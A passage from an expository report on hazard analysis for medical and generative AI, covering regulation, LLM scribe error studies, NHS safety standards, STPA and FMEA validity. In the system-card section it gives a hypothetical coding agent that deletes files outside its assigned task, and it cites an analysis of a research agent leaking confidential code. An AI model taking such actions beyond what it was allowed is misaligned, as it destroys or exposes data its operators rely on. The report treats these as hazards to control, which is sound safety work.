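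The Chamber also argues that the FDA should not presume that a device is riskier just because patients use it. The risk depends largely on whether a clinician sees the output before anyone acts on it, so a tool that prepares questions for a later appointment carries much less risk than one that recommends changing a dose today. The distinction is fair, but the insulin conversation shows that the same product can move from the first use to the second within minutes.

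Groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance because they say developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools (Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This makes sense for the model's errors, which a doctor cannot investigate, but less sense for the parts of a record that only a hospital can supply, such as how long patients wait after a wrong answer. The proposal also leaves open how to divide responsibility between the chatbot's maker and the foundation model's developer.

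The disagreement predates the discussion paper. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that, after an FDA advisory meeting in late 2024, the device industry group AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its procedures.

### Whether foundation models need approval themselves

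All of this concerns medical products. Innolitics quotes the agency as saying that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". Some researchers would require approval for the foundation models themselves, whatever their use.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) makes the fullest case for applying FDA-style oversight to foundation models. The institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts and reviewed the literature on the FDA's oversight. It concludes that foundation models are at least as complex and novel as the devices in the FDA's highest risk class, and potentially as dangerous. Because companies in every part of the economy build on the same few models, one flaw can spread to all their products. The institute wants governments to adopt the features of FDA oversight that it credits with reducing risk: closer scrutiny of riskier and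 newer products, regulators' access to a company's data, and a burden of proof on the developer.

A developer would need approval before putting a foundation model on the market, and its application would include an outside audit. High-risk products built on the model would need a second approval from the regulator for their sector. After release, companies at every level would report incidents and near misses, and regulators could make them restrict or withdraw a model that proved harmful.

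The main difficulty is that device approval depends on an intended use. The FDA can ask whether a hip detector is safe and effective because it knows which patients and staff the detector is for and what happens after a wrong answer. A foundation model may write advertisements in one product and advise on insulin in another, so nobody can state its probability of harm or weigh a residual risk against a benefit. The Ada Lovelace Institute concedes that medical devices are not general purpose, that the FDA therefore assesses them in narrow contexts, and that regulators may need new methods for unexpected capabilities and for risks to society as a whole. It also warns that high compliance costs could favour large companies and that regulators may depend too heavily on the industry's expertise.

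The interviews and literature are good evidence of how the FDA works, but they cannot show that the same oversight would make foundation models safer. They support the second gate much better than the first. A regulator reviewing the insulin chatbot could apply nearly everything in ISO 14971, with the adjustments described above. A regulator reviewing the underlying model could require an account of known failure modes, tests for dangers that do not depend on a particular product, and notice of changes. This would help everyone who builds on the model, but it would resemble a thorough model card more than a device approval.

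Governments could require documentation before an approval system exists. AI Now Institute's *FDA for AI* (2024), a memo on a discussion among experts on the FDA, medicine and AI, argues that record-keeping would make AI companies examine their own practices and give authorities a legal basis for acting after something goes wrong. The second benefit is easier to secure. If a file shows that a developer knew its model confused two drugs and told none of its customers, a regulator or court has specific evidence to act on.

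## Hazard files written for generative and agentic systems

A growing number of doctors use an *ambient scribe*, a tool that records a consultation and drafts the note with a language model. It is a good first case for a hazard file on generative AI because a reviewer can compare any note with what the doctor and patient said, even though nobody can list in advance all the notes it will write.

### Errors in notes drafted by a language model

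In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check such notes sentence by sentence. The notes were written by GPT-4, released in 2023, and nearly all the consultations were mock primary care appointments from a public dataset. The team produced 450 notes by running 18 experiments on 25 consultations each, usually changing the prompt or the workflow between experiments. Two doctors compared each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

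A sentence in the note with no support in the transcript counted as a *hallucination*. A clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that was missing from the note counted as an *omission*. The doctors marked either error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts |
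| Rate per sentence | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination is more likely than an omission to be major. But omissions were so much more common that they accounted for 286 of the 370 major errors. A hospital that checked only for hallucinations would miss most major errors.

Per-sentence rates also make errors seem rarer than they are. An average note had 29 sentences, so a rate of 1.47 per cent means about 42 hallucinated sentences in every 100 notes.

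The researchers sorted the hallucinations into four types. Fabrications, which had no basis in the transcript, made up 43 per cent, and negations, which contradicted a clinically relevant fact, made up 30 per cent. The rest mixed up unrelated topics or gave a condition a cause that nobody had mentioned. These are types of error, not yet failure modes, because the classification doesn't identify the conditions under which the model makes them.

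The experiments come closer to identifying conditions, because they show how much the errors depend on the workflow. In one, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. This produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, although the extra step seems a sensible precaution. In another series, better instructions for structured notes cut the major omissions in 25 notes from 61 to none, and left three hallucinations. The overall rate of 1.47 per cent is an average over good and bad configurations, so no hospital should enter it in a hazard file as the error rate of its own product.

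Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best configurations made fewer errors than earlier research had found in human-written notes. The evidence is thin. They picked those configurations after seeing the results, and finding no major omissions in 25 notes is compatible with a true rate of up to 11 per cent of notes having one. Clinicians who wrote notes for one of the experiments hallucinated slightly more than the model but omitted less. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which sells a scribe.

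### From an error in a note to a harmed patient

The team graded the risks by severity and likelihood, using a grid modelled on device certification. Severity runs from a minor upset to the death of several patients, and likelihood from "very low", under 1 per cent, to "very high", over 90 per cent. The likelihood bands are too wide for a tool that people use all day. At a hospital that drafts 200,000 notes a year, an error in 0.5 per cent of them would be rated "very low" but occur 1,000 times. A test on 25 notes also can't establish that an error belongs in the lowest band, since one error in 25 is already 4 per cent.

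The grading also assumes a worst case in which no clinician reviews or corrects the draft note, as TORTUS explains on its website. That is a cautious choice when nobody has measured how well review works, but it means the study does not estimate how many errors reach the patient's record.

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reports that reviewers at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 consultations. Clinicians let 67 of those recommendations, more than half, into the final documentation. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, so harmful text in a record does not always lead to a harmed patient. The Kenyan tool gave advice instead of writing notes, and doctors may be better at checking an account of a conversation they have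 just had. But if a hazard file relies on the doctor's review as its main control, somebody needs to measure how often that review catches errors.

Few studies attempt this kind of analysis. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients. Hallucination rates in the studies ranged from 1.47 to 61.6 per cent, and differences in tasks and definitions probably explain as much of that range as differences in model quality.

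### Hazard logs in England's NHS

Device regulation requires a file for each product, and England's National Health Service (NHS) also requires one for each hospital that installs it. The NHS standard DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a digital system, and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys it. Both organisations must keep a *hazard log*, which lists the hazards with their causes, risk ratings and controls, and a *clinical safety case*, which is an evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for its stated use. A clinical safety officer, who is a clinician trained in digital safety, must carry out the assessment.

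Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* that a manufacturer can reuse one safety case for every customer, but each customer must write its own DCB0160 assessment. Two English hospitals with the same head-scan model would therefore need separate hazard logs, and the hospital with few radiologists at night would have to address the longer wait in its log.

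NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* applies the standards to scribes. It tells hospitals to obtain the supplier's safety case and then write their own log. The clinical hazards it names are missing information, incorrect information or context, and late output. The likely causes it describes include a scribe recording a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis, a scribe misunderstanding an accent or a speech disorder, and doctors trusting the draft too much.

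Misuse gets much attention because many AI scribes accept free-text instructions. A doctor who only wants a differently formatted note could unintentionally get feedback on their own performance or prompts to take some action. NHS England expects suppliers to build in safeguards that keep the output within the intended use, and warns that a product may acquire unintended new functions.

The main control is that users review and approve every output. This should work better for hallucinations than for omissions. In the experiments by Asgari and colleagues, the average transcript had 110 sentences and the average note 29. A doctor reviewing the note can see an invented sentence, but has to remember what was said to notice that something is missing. Another recommendation, that the scribe write directly into the record system, is stronger because it depends less on attention. Staff don't have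 to copy and paste the note, so they can't paste it into the wrong patient's record.

After installation, the hospital should audit notes and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, even during a pilot.

These duties became more important in July 2026. Previously, a scribe that summarised consultations for medical use counted as a medical device, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) explains that new guidance from the UK's device regulator exempts some products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. Scribes that support diagnosis or treatment, or that act automatically, are still devices. The NHS standards apply to a scribe whether or not it is a device, so an exempt product still needs a risk file because of them. The same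 letter advises hospitals to secure a contractual right to check performance whenever the supplier updates the model.

Health bodies need only "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, which date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* nevertheless tells developers that the assessment is legally required. After the 2018 versions were published, Parliament provided for a duty to comply, which future versions will probably use.

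In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to all 239 NHS trusts and regional boards in England. Of the digital tools they received data on, 70 per cent had no documented safety case under either standard, and only 17 per cent had both. The survey covers digital tools of every kind. A missing document means that nobody could produce a file when asked, but it doesn't prove that nobody considered the risks.

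Staffing may explain part of this. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS* reports on a follow-up study that found a median of one full-time safety officer post per organisation. The median NHS hospital trust in the survey had 49 digital tools, so one officer could spend four or five working days a year on each. That may be enough for an appointment system that rarely changes, but it is not much for an AI scribe whose supplier updates the language model every few months.

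NHS England acknowledges that the current standards do not adequately address AI or ambient scribes. Eleven focus groups in 2025 also wanted better coverage of interactions between complex systems and of monitoring after installation, but all eleven wanted the standards to stay mandatory. NHS England plans to publish example hazard logs and safety cases for scribes during 2026 and 2027. England's health safety investigator has opened an inquiry into the use of scribes in hospitals (HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*).

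### System-theoretic process analysis, step by step

NHS England expects that scribes will later create discharge summaries and order medicines and tests. A tool that does this is an *agent*, because it takes actions as well as producing text. A hazard log for an agent has to cover the interactions between the tool, the doctor and the other systems, which are the focus of *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA).

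Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed STPA, and Leveson and Thomas set out its four steps in a 2018 handbook. They treat safety as a matter of control. Harm happens when the people and machines responsible for keeping a process within safe limits fail to do so, even if every part works as designed. Suppose a hospital's AI scribe drafts the note and any medication orders, and the doctor signs them.

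The first step is to name the *losses* (outcomes that those involved find unacceptable, such as injury to a patient) and then the hazards that could lead to them. Mylius (2025) explains in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that the handbook defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. For the scribe, one hazard is that a patient's signed orders differ from what the doctor decided. ISO 14971 would call this a hazardous situation, so anyone who combines the two methods should say which definition they are using. Inverting the hazard gives the safety constraint that signed orders must match the doctor's decisions.

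In STPA, a loss can involve anything stakeholders care about, including money, reputation or fair treatment. This makes STPA easier to use outside medicine than ISO 14971, which defines harm more narrowly.

The second step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls what. The supplier chooses the model and its standing instructions. The scribe drafts orders, the doctor signs or changes them, and the ordering system sends them to the pharmacy. The diagram shows these *control actions* and the feedback each controller receives, such as the draft on the doctor's screen. A missing feedback line often shows a problem. For instance, if nobody tells the supplier which drafts doctors correct, the supplier can't fix a recurring mistake.

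In the third step, the analyst considers four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. The results are called *unsafe control actions*.

| Control action | Not taken | Taken, but unsafe | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe drafts an order | Doctor prescribes an antibiotic and the scribe drafts nothing | Scribe orders a medicine that the doctor mentioned only as a possibility | Scribe drafts the order before the patient mentions an allergy and does not revise it | Scribe puts a one-week course on the repeat list |
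| Doctor signs the order | Doctor overlooks the draft, so the pharmacy never gets it | Doctor signs a draft with the wrong dose | Doctor signs in the evening, after the patient has gone home without the medicine | Not applicable |

The last step is to work out *causal scenarios* (the handbook calls them loss scenarios), which explain how each unsafe action could happen. The doctor might sign a wrong dose because the clinic is running late, because the screen shows the name of the drug but not the change in dose, or because the last 200 drafts were correct. Each scenario points to a possible control. Showing the change in dose on the screen would address the second cause but do little about the third.

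The analyst can then derive design requirements. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) notes that each requirement traces back to a specific hazard and loss, which is the traceability ISO 14971 requires of a risk management file.

### Why STPA needs no list of outputs

STPA lists a system's control actions instead of its outputs. People design the control actions, so their number is limited. If the scribe and everyone around it have ten control actions between them, the analyst has 40 cells to fill in, four for each action, however many notes the scribe writes. Every draft with a wrong dose belongs in the same cell, whatever caused the mistake.

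The analyst then looks for a control that works for the whole cell, such as the dose filter suggested for the patient chatbot. If there isn't one, as with tactless advice to a grieving patient, STPA identifies the problem but does little to solve it.

STPA also does not estimate probabilities, so the hospital still needs tests and audits to learn whether doctors sign ten wrong orders a year or a thousand. The analysis also depends on a complete diagram. If the analyst forgets that nurses can sign orders too, the table will omit every unsafe action by a nurse, and nothing in it will reveal the gap.

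### Text-to-image tools

The most complete published comparison of STPA with failure mode and effects analysis on a generative system covers text-to-image models. For *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop, evaluate or manage such models. They then applied both methods to preparing the training data, building the model into a product, and using the product to plan a film.

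The researchers derived six losses from the artists' and developers' values: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. None is an injury, but the researchers did not have to change either method to cover them. One hazard for the training data was a dataset that is not diverse.

| Part of the process | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
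| Preparing training data | 22 | 22 |
| Building the product | 14 | 16 |
| Using the product | 11 | 9 |

Each method produced 47 entries, but the entries differ. Both methods found that a filter meant to remove foreign words could also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the product might work less well for artists from those groups. Only STPA found problems in how teams interact. In one, the team responsible for ethical requirements sends them to the product team too late for anyone to build the filters. In another, the product team never sees the results of the filter that checks finished images, so it may set the model's limits wrongly.

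Rismani and colleagues needed no details of the model for any of this, which is encouraging for companies that build on a foundation model they can't inspect. They also covered a lot in little time. The lead researcher spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, whereas Mylius cites a pilot of STPA at Google that took two engineers five months of part-time work.

They describe the result as a proof of concept. They had no access to a company's actual process, so they drew the diagrams from interviews and public documents. They also found it hard to divide the model into components or controllers, so they left out its internal workings. None of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They checked their entries against problems others had already reported, and this check can confirm a known problem but can't show whether a new one is real.

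### AI agents, and tools that write hazard analyses

Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent doing research inside the company that developed it, and traced how the company could lose confidential code through both weaknesses in the surrounding checks and the model's own behaviour. The analysis covered one loss and one of 18 hazards, and worked through only a few of the unsafe control actions. Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods "may" miss. This caution is appropriate because no second team analysed the same agent without STPA.

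Working cell by cell makes STPA thorough but slow, so several groups want language models to do part of the work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* suggests that the models could take over repetitive parts of the analysis and help keep it consistent. Mylius also expects a systematic method to leave less for human experts to do.

A hazard analysis written by a language model can itself contain omissions and inventions, however. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) takes up this problem by applying STPA to such a tool. Its controllers are the language model, the software that validates the model's answers, a step that puts answers to a vote, a gate that decides when to release the report, and the engineer on call. The analysis found these hazards, among others:

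- the tool calls the language model without logging the call;
- the tool attributes two parts of one analysis to different versions of the model, and nobody notices;
- the written rules that guide the model change between runs;
- the tool emails a report that still contains validation errors;
- someone tampers with the system description and so steers the analysis.

Each hazard led to a safety constraint. Most of the hazards concern the surrounding record-keeping, and a clever prompt would not prevent them. They also apply to any failure-mode file that software helps to write. Without knowing which version of a model produced an entry, nobody can repeat the analysis behind it.

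Constraints like these make an analysis reproducible but not complete. A tool could log every call, keep its rules fixed and still omit the nurses who sign orders. People who know the workplace have to look for that kind of gap.

### System cards compared with a device record

Leading AI laboratories publish a *system card* with most major models, and some also publish separate risk reports. A system card usually describes tests for dangerous capabilities, bad behaviour that testers observed, and the developer's safeguards. It is the closest public equivalent to a failure-mode file for a general-purpose model. In some ways it is better than a device maker's file, which is normally confidential.

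Suppose a card reports that a model, working as a coding agent, deleted files outside its assigned task in 2 of 1,000 test runs. A company that wants to let the agent work on its customer database could use this finding to start a hazard record, but would have to fill in several fields itself.

| Part of a device record | What a system card typically offers |
|---|---|
| Version | The name of the model, but not the tools and instructions that a customer adds |
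| Failure mode and conditions | Often detailed, with examples from tests |
| Deployment context | A general description of expected uses |
| Hazardous situation and harm | Scenarios for catastrophic risks, and little on ordinary mishaps in a particular business |
| Probability | A rate in tests, without the probability that harm follows |
| Control | The developer's training methods and filters |
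| Check that the control works | Tests of the developer's own safeguards |
| Owner | Seldom a named person or post for each failure |
| Review trigger | Usually the next model, which gets its own card |

As with a model card, the developer can't fill most of these gaps because it doesn't know how the system is deployed. For example, it can't know whether the company has given the agent access only to a copy of the database, which would remove the hazard almost entirely.

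The missing owner and review trigger are harder to excuse. A developer could name the team responsible for reducing unwanted deletions and commit to updating the entry after a set number of customer reports. Without these, the card describes the system only as of its release, and a reader can't tell a month later whether it is still accurate.

Laboratories also deploy their own models, in the products they sell and in their research. They know the users, permissions and safeguards for those uses, so they could keep a complete record.

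Another weakness is how the laboratories look for hazards. Mylius found that the leading developers' safety frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but described no systematic method for identifying hazards. A workshop of good experts may well find the most important hazards, but a reader of a card can't tell whether the developer considered and dismissed a missing hazard or never thought of it. In an STPA table, the reader can at least see an empty cell.

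### An illustrative record for a language-model system

A record for an open-ended system works better if it starts from a harm and the controls against it rather than from a particular wrong output. The record below is for the scribe that drafts medicine orders, and all its figures and arrangements are illustrative. The fields for monitoring, the stop rule and the owner follow Sebin and Karaman Sebin, who suggest that every control point have indicators, a responsible person, a review schedule, an escalation criterion and an agreed response. They present these as safeguards that still need testing.

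| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| System and setting | Scribe that drafts notes and medicine orders in one hospital's outpatient clinics. A doctor signs every order |
| Harm | Injury from a wrong medicine or dose, or from going without a medicine |
| Hazardous situation | The signed orders differ from what the doctor decided |
| Unsafe control actions | Scribe drafts a wrong order, drafts none or drafts it too early; doctor signs without noticing |
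| Known failure modes | Scribe leaves out changes mentioned in passing, treats a possible treatment as decided, and confuses similar drug names in noisy rooms. This list is incomplete |
| First estimate | 50,000 consultations a year with a medicine change × 0.02 with a wrong draft × 0.4 that the doctor misses = 400 hazardous situations. 1 in 50 causes injury, so 8 injuries |
| Design control | Scribe cannot draft orders for insulin, blood thinners or opioids. Doctors enter these by hand |
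| Protective control | Doctor enters the number of medicine changes. The ordering system blocks signing if the draft has a different number, exceeds a dose limit or conflicts with a recorded allergy |
| Information for safety | Training on what scribes tend to leave out |
| Check that the controls are in place | Weekly test orders with deliberate errors, on a dummy patient in the live system |
| Check that they work | In a simulated clinic, the ordering system blocked 60 of 80 wrong drafts that doctors had missed |
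| Residual risk | 100 hazardous situations and 2 injuries a year |
| Monitoring | A pharmacist compares 200 consultations a month with the recordings. The ordering system counts blocked drafts |
| Stop rule | If the pharmacist finds three wrong sets of signed orders in one month, doctors enter all orders by hand until someone finds the cause |
| Owner | Chief pharmacist. The clinical safety officer maintains the record |
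| Version | Separate numbers for the language model, its instructions, the note template and the ordering system |
| Review trigger | A change to any of these, a new clinic or language, any injury, or six months |

If the scribe starts making a new kind of mistake, such as reading "fifteen" as "fifty", the hospital adds it to the known failure modes. The harm, the hazardous situation and the controls stay the same, so the hospital only has to check whether the controls catch the new mistake. The dose limit would catch 50 milligrams of a drug with a maximum dose of 20 milligrams, but not of one with a maximum of 100.

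The 2 per cent rate comes from a pre-launch audit in which 8 of 400 drafts were wrong. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 1 to 4 per cent, so the first estimate could reasonably range from 4 to 16 injuries a year, even if the other two figures are right. The estimate leaves out insulin and the other excluded medicines because the scribe has never been able to draft them.

The hospital tested the ordering system on drafts whose errors doctors had already missed. Both doctors and the software can easily spot a draft with ten times the usual dose, but both can miss a plausible dose of the wrong drug. If the hospital had tested on all wrong drafts, the software might have blocked 90 per cent of them, and the record would have understated the residual risk.

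Before deciding whether two injuries a year are acceptable, the hospital should find out how many injuries result when doctors type the orders themselves, because that number is unlikely to be zero.

The monthly review is slow to detect a failure in the ordering system. With all the controls working, 0.2 per cent of consultations should end with a wrong set of signed orders, and a sample of 200 would contain three or more by chance in fewer than one month in a hundred. If the ordering system stopped blocking anything, the rate would rise to 0.8 per cent, but the sample would still reach three in only about one month in five. The count of blocked drafts is much quicker. It should include about 25 real errors a month, as well as false alarms, so a drop to zero would be obvious within days. But it can't reveal a new kind of error that passes the check, so the pharmacist still has to listen to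 the recordings.

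## Whether hazard analysis predicts the failures that later occur

The record for the AI scribe lists three known failure modes and marks the list as incomplete. Researchers have measured how incomplete such lists can be, mainly in hospital pharmacy and radiotherapy, by comparing them with incident reports or with a second team's list. Their studies test whether different teams produce the same analysis, whether the list includes the failures that occur, and whether the ranking puts the most dangerous failures first. Success on one doesn't guarantee success on another, since two teams could produce identical lists that both omit a failure that later occurs.

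### Four tests of one hospital analysis

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) reports the broadest check. In 2009, two teams from different hospitals in one English NHS trust each carried out an FMEA on prescribing, giving and monitoring the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers then tested the validity of the analyses in four ways.

**Face validity** is whether the analysis looks right to an observer. A researcher followed pharmacists on the wards for two weeks, spent two days in the laboratories and drew a separate map of the process. This map had the same main steps as the teams' maps, so the teams understood the work they were analysing.

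**Content validity** is whether other experts think the analysis covers what it should. The researchers sent the results to 56 staff who had been invited to join the teams but had not taken part. Only three replied, all senior doctors. One named important failures that the teams had missed, such as not checking for allergies, and disagreed with some of the scores. Another questioned the evidence for the scoring scales, and the third was satisfied. The replies show that the analysis had gaps, but three are too few to estimate how many.

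Criterion validity is agreement with an independent measure, here the trust's incident database. The database held 22 relevant incidents from three years, and the teams had listed failures of the same type for 13 of them (59 per cent). Of the nine they missed, seven were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route, for example by mouth instead of into a vein. The teams' estimates of how often each failure happened had little relation to how often staff reported it.

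A score has **construct validity** if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The researchers concluded that the risk priority number lacks construct validity because it multiplies ratings that are only ranks.

The incidents happened before the teams did their analysis, and team members worked in the same hospitals and could have remembered some of the incidents, so this was arguably easier than a strict test of prediction. They still did not list omitted doses. With only 22 incidents, the 95 per cent interval around the 59 per cent figure is wide, from about 39 to 77 per cent.

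### Whether two teams find the same risks

The two antibiotic teams drew similar maps of the process but identified few of the same failures, and they rated the severity of the shared ones differently. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) summarizes these results and reports its own comparison at a London service that monitors patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots.

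They held two workshops on the same day, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. Both groups had the same facilitators and diagram of the clinic's tasks. One group used a healthcare version of FMEA, and the other used the structured what-if technique, a quicker method in which facilitators ask what would happen if each step went wrong.

| | What-if workshop | FMEA workshop |
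|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Fully matched in the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly matched | 11 | 14 |
| Not in the other list | 33 | 42 |

(The numbers of matches differ because one broad entry can match two narrow ones.)

More than half of the risks on each list were missing from the other. The overlap was no better for the most serious risks. The FMEA group put 12 risks in its highest category for further action. The what-if group missed seven of them completely, including the risk of recording the wrong dose, and only partly covered the other five.

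Potts and colleagues used the overlap between the two lists to estimate the total number of risks, with a method that biologists use to count animals. The FMEA group found about 37 per cent of the risks on the other list. If it found the same share of all risks, the total would be roughly 72 / 0.37 = 195. Their more exact formula gives 190. The two lists contain about 110 different risks between them, so both groups would have missed about 80.

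That estimate assumes that every risk is equally easy to find. If some are obvious and others obscure, the groups will overlap on the obvious ones and the true total will be higher than estimated. The two researchers who compared the lists also agreed only moderately at first on which entries matched, and a stricter definition of a match raises the estimate. The experiment can't separate the effect of the method from that of the people, because each group used only one method.

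Neither list matched the problems the clinic already knew about from incident investigations, staff interviews and governance meetings. Communication with family doctors and other services was a key problem, but both workshops largely missed it, as did the diagram, which covered only tasks under the clinic's control. Neither group mentioned hygiene or safe needle handling, although the clinic takes blood samples.

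The team could easily make the same mistake with the AI scribe. If the hospital's diagram includes only its own staff and software, the team may never discuss what happens when the supplier changes the language model.

### Whether the list includes the failures that occur

Radiotherapy has the most evidence on whether hazard analysis predicts later failures, because its departments use FMEA widely and many keep their own incident databases. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes how a team of seven at a UK cancer centre spent about 30 hours of staff time listing 36 failure modes for lung radiotherapy. Over two years, the centre treated 750 lung radiotherapy patients and staff reported 38 incidents, none of which caused harm. The team had not anticipated 13 of them: six delays, three problems with appointment times,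 two missed scans, one failure to tell a patient that the aim of treatment had changed, and one software fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable.

Gilmore and Rowbottom compare this result with an earlier study of high-precision radiotherapy, *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2015). The team in that study listed 63 failure modes but missed 13 of the 33 near misses that staff reported, or 39 per cent. The abstract gives 17 per cent, which looks much better than the UK result, because it divides the 13 by all 76 failures from both sources, including 43 that the team listed but nobody reported.

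Two other studies used a list of failure modes that existed before the incidents. *A Quantitative Assessment of Safety Measures in a Radiation Oncology Clinic* (2010), the closest to a real forecast, compares a list of 159 failure modes with the events that staff reported in the next three months. In *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (2024), Kornek, Lotter and colleagues collected reports at a German hospital for 15 months and checked them against 23 failure modes.

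| Setting | Failure modes listed | Reported events | Events of a type the team had listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two antibiotics, England | Two teams' lists | 22 | 13 (59%) |
| Radiotherapy clinic, 2010 | 159 | 24 | 10 (42%) |
| High-precision radiotherapy, US | 63 | 33 | 20 (61%) |
| Lung radiotherapy, UK | 36 | 38 | 25 (66%) |
| General radiotherapy, Germany | 23 | 37 | 22 (59%) |

The German row covers adverse events and near misses, not minor inconveniences. The team had foreseen 5 of the 6 adverse events but only 17 of the 31 near misses.

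The longest list had the lowest score, probably in part because teams differ in how broadly they word their entries. At the UK centre, "Planner produces an undeliverable plan" counts as one failure mode and covers any incident of that kind, whatever the cause. A team could cover every possible incident with the single entry "patient receives the wrong treatment", but that entry would not help anyone choose a control.

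It is unclear whether the missed failures are less serious. Yang and colleagues found that they were, on average, but an earlier conference abstract of the work, *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014), mentions that three of the 13 were rated severe or critical in the incident system. Kornek and colleagues added 16 failure modes to their original 23 because of the reports, and found that the two groups had similar risk scores. This may be because they had already set aside reports with negligible effects.

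Many of the missed failures were omissions or delays. The antibiotic teams overlooked omitted doses, and 11 of the 13 incidents missed at the UK centre were delays, appointment problems or scans that were not taken. Gilmore and Rowbottom observe that their team had talked mainly about wrong actions and had neglected inaction and delay. A team could overlook an AI scribe's omissions in the same way, even though omissions made up most of the major errors in the study of GPT-4's notes. STPA prompts the analyst to consider both inaction and delay, which is a good reason to use it, although none of these studies tested whether it would have identified the missed incidents.

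### Why incident reports are an imperfect yardstick

Reports capture only a small share of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite one study in which reporting systems detected about 6 per cent of the adverse events that reviewers found in patients' notes, and another in which spontaneous reports identified 1 per cent of prescribing errors.

Under-reporting probably affects some types of failure more than others, which can distort estimates of how many failures a list covers. Suppose a clinic has 100 failures of types on its list and 100 of other types, and staff report 20 per cent of the listed failures and 5 per cent of the unlisted ones. The database will contain 20 listed failures and 5 unlisted ones, so the list will seem to cover 80 per cent of failures when it covers half. This could happen if people notice a failure more readily after someone has named it. The German hospital's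 reporting screen showed the listed failure modes as buttons, which may have made them easier to report than a new problem. At the UK centre, doctors reported none of the 38 incidents, so the database may contain few of the mistakes that only doctors would see.

Prevention distorts the comparison in the opposite direction, by lowering the score of a useful analysis. Suppose a clinic would have 20 failures a year and its team has foreseen the types behind 10 of them. If the team's new controls prevent 8 of those 10, the clinic will have 12 failures, of which the team foresaw 2, and the score will fall from 50 to 17 per cent. This may partly explain the low score in the 2010 study, which counted events after the analysis. It can't explain the omitted doses in the antibiotic study, because those incidents happened before the analysis.

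For the same reason, a listed failure that never appears in the reports isn't necessarily a false alarm. Staff at the German hospital never reported 12 of the 23 original failure modes. Kornek and colleagues suggest that these might be too rare to have occurred yet, that the controls might be working, or that staff might not be reporting them. Eight of the 12 were expected to occur once a year or less, so rarity is a likely explanation for those, but the reports can't show which explanation applies to the other four.

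These studies are therefore good evidence that lists have gaps, since each missed incident is an example. They are much weaker evidence of how large the gaps are, and almost no evidence of how many entries are unnecessary.

### Why multiplying the ratings adds error

Even a complete list would need a sensible ranking, because no hospital can deal with every failure at once. The risk priority number is a poor way to rank failures because it multiplies *ordinal* ratings, which show only the order of the categories. The number assigned to each category is therefore arbitrary, and so is the resulting product.

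Suppose a team sorts severity into four categories, numbered 1 to 4, and multiplies severity by occurrence to rank failures. Failure A has severity 2 and occurrence 4, so it scores 2 × 4 = 8. Failure B has severity 3 and occurrence 3, so it scores 3 × 3 = 9 and ranks first. If the team instead numbers the same severity categories 1, 4, 5 and 10, A scores 4 × 4 = 16 and B scores 5 × 3 = 15, so A ranks first. The failures haven't changed, and neither numbering is more correct.

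Multiplication also magnifies disagreements. A failure rated 5 on all three scales scores 125. A team that rates it one point lower on each scale gets 64, and a team that rates it one point higher on each gets 216. Shebl and colleagues, drawing on work by the engineer Bowles, show that the effect of a single point also varies. Ratings of 3, 8 and 8 for severity, occurrence and detection give 192, and so do ratings of 8, 3 and 8. One more point of severity raises the first score to 256 but the second only to 216.

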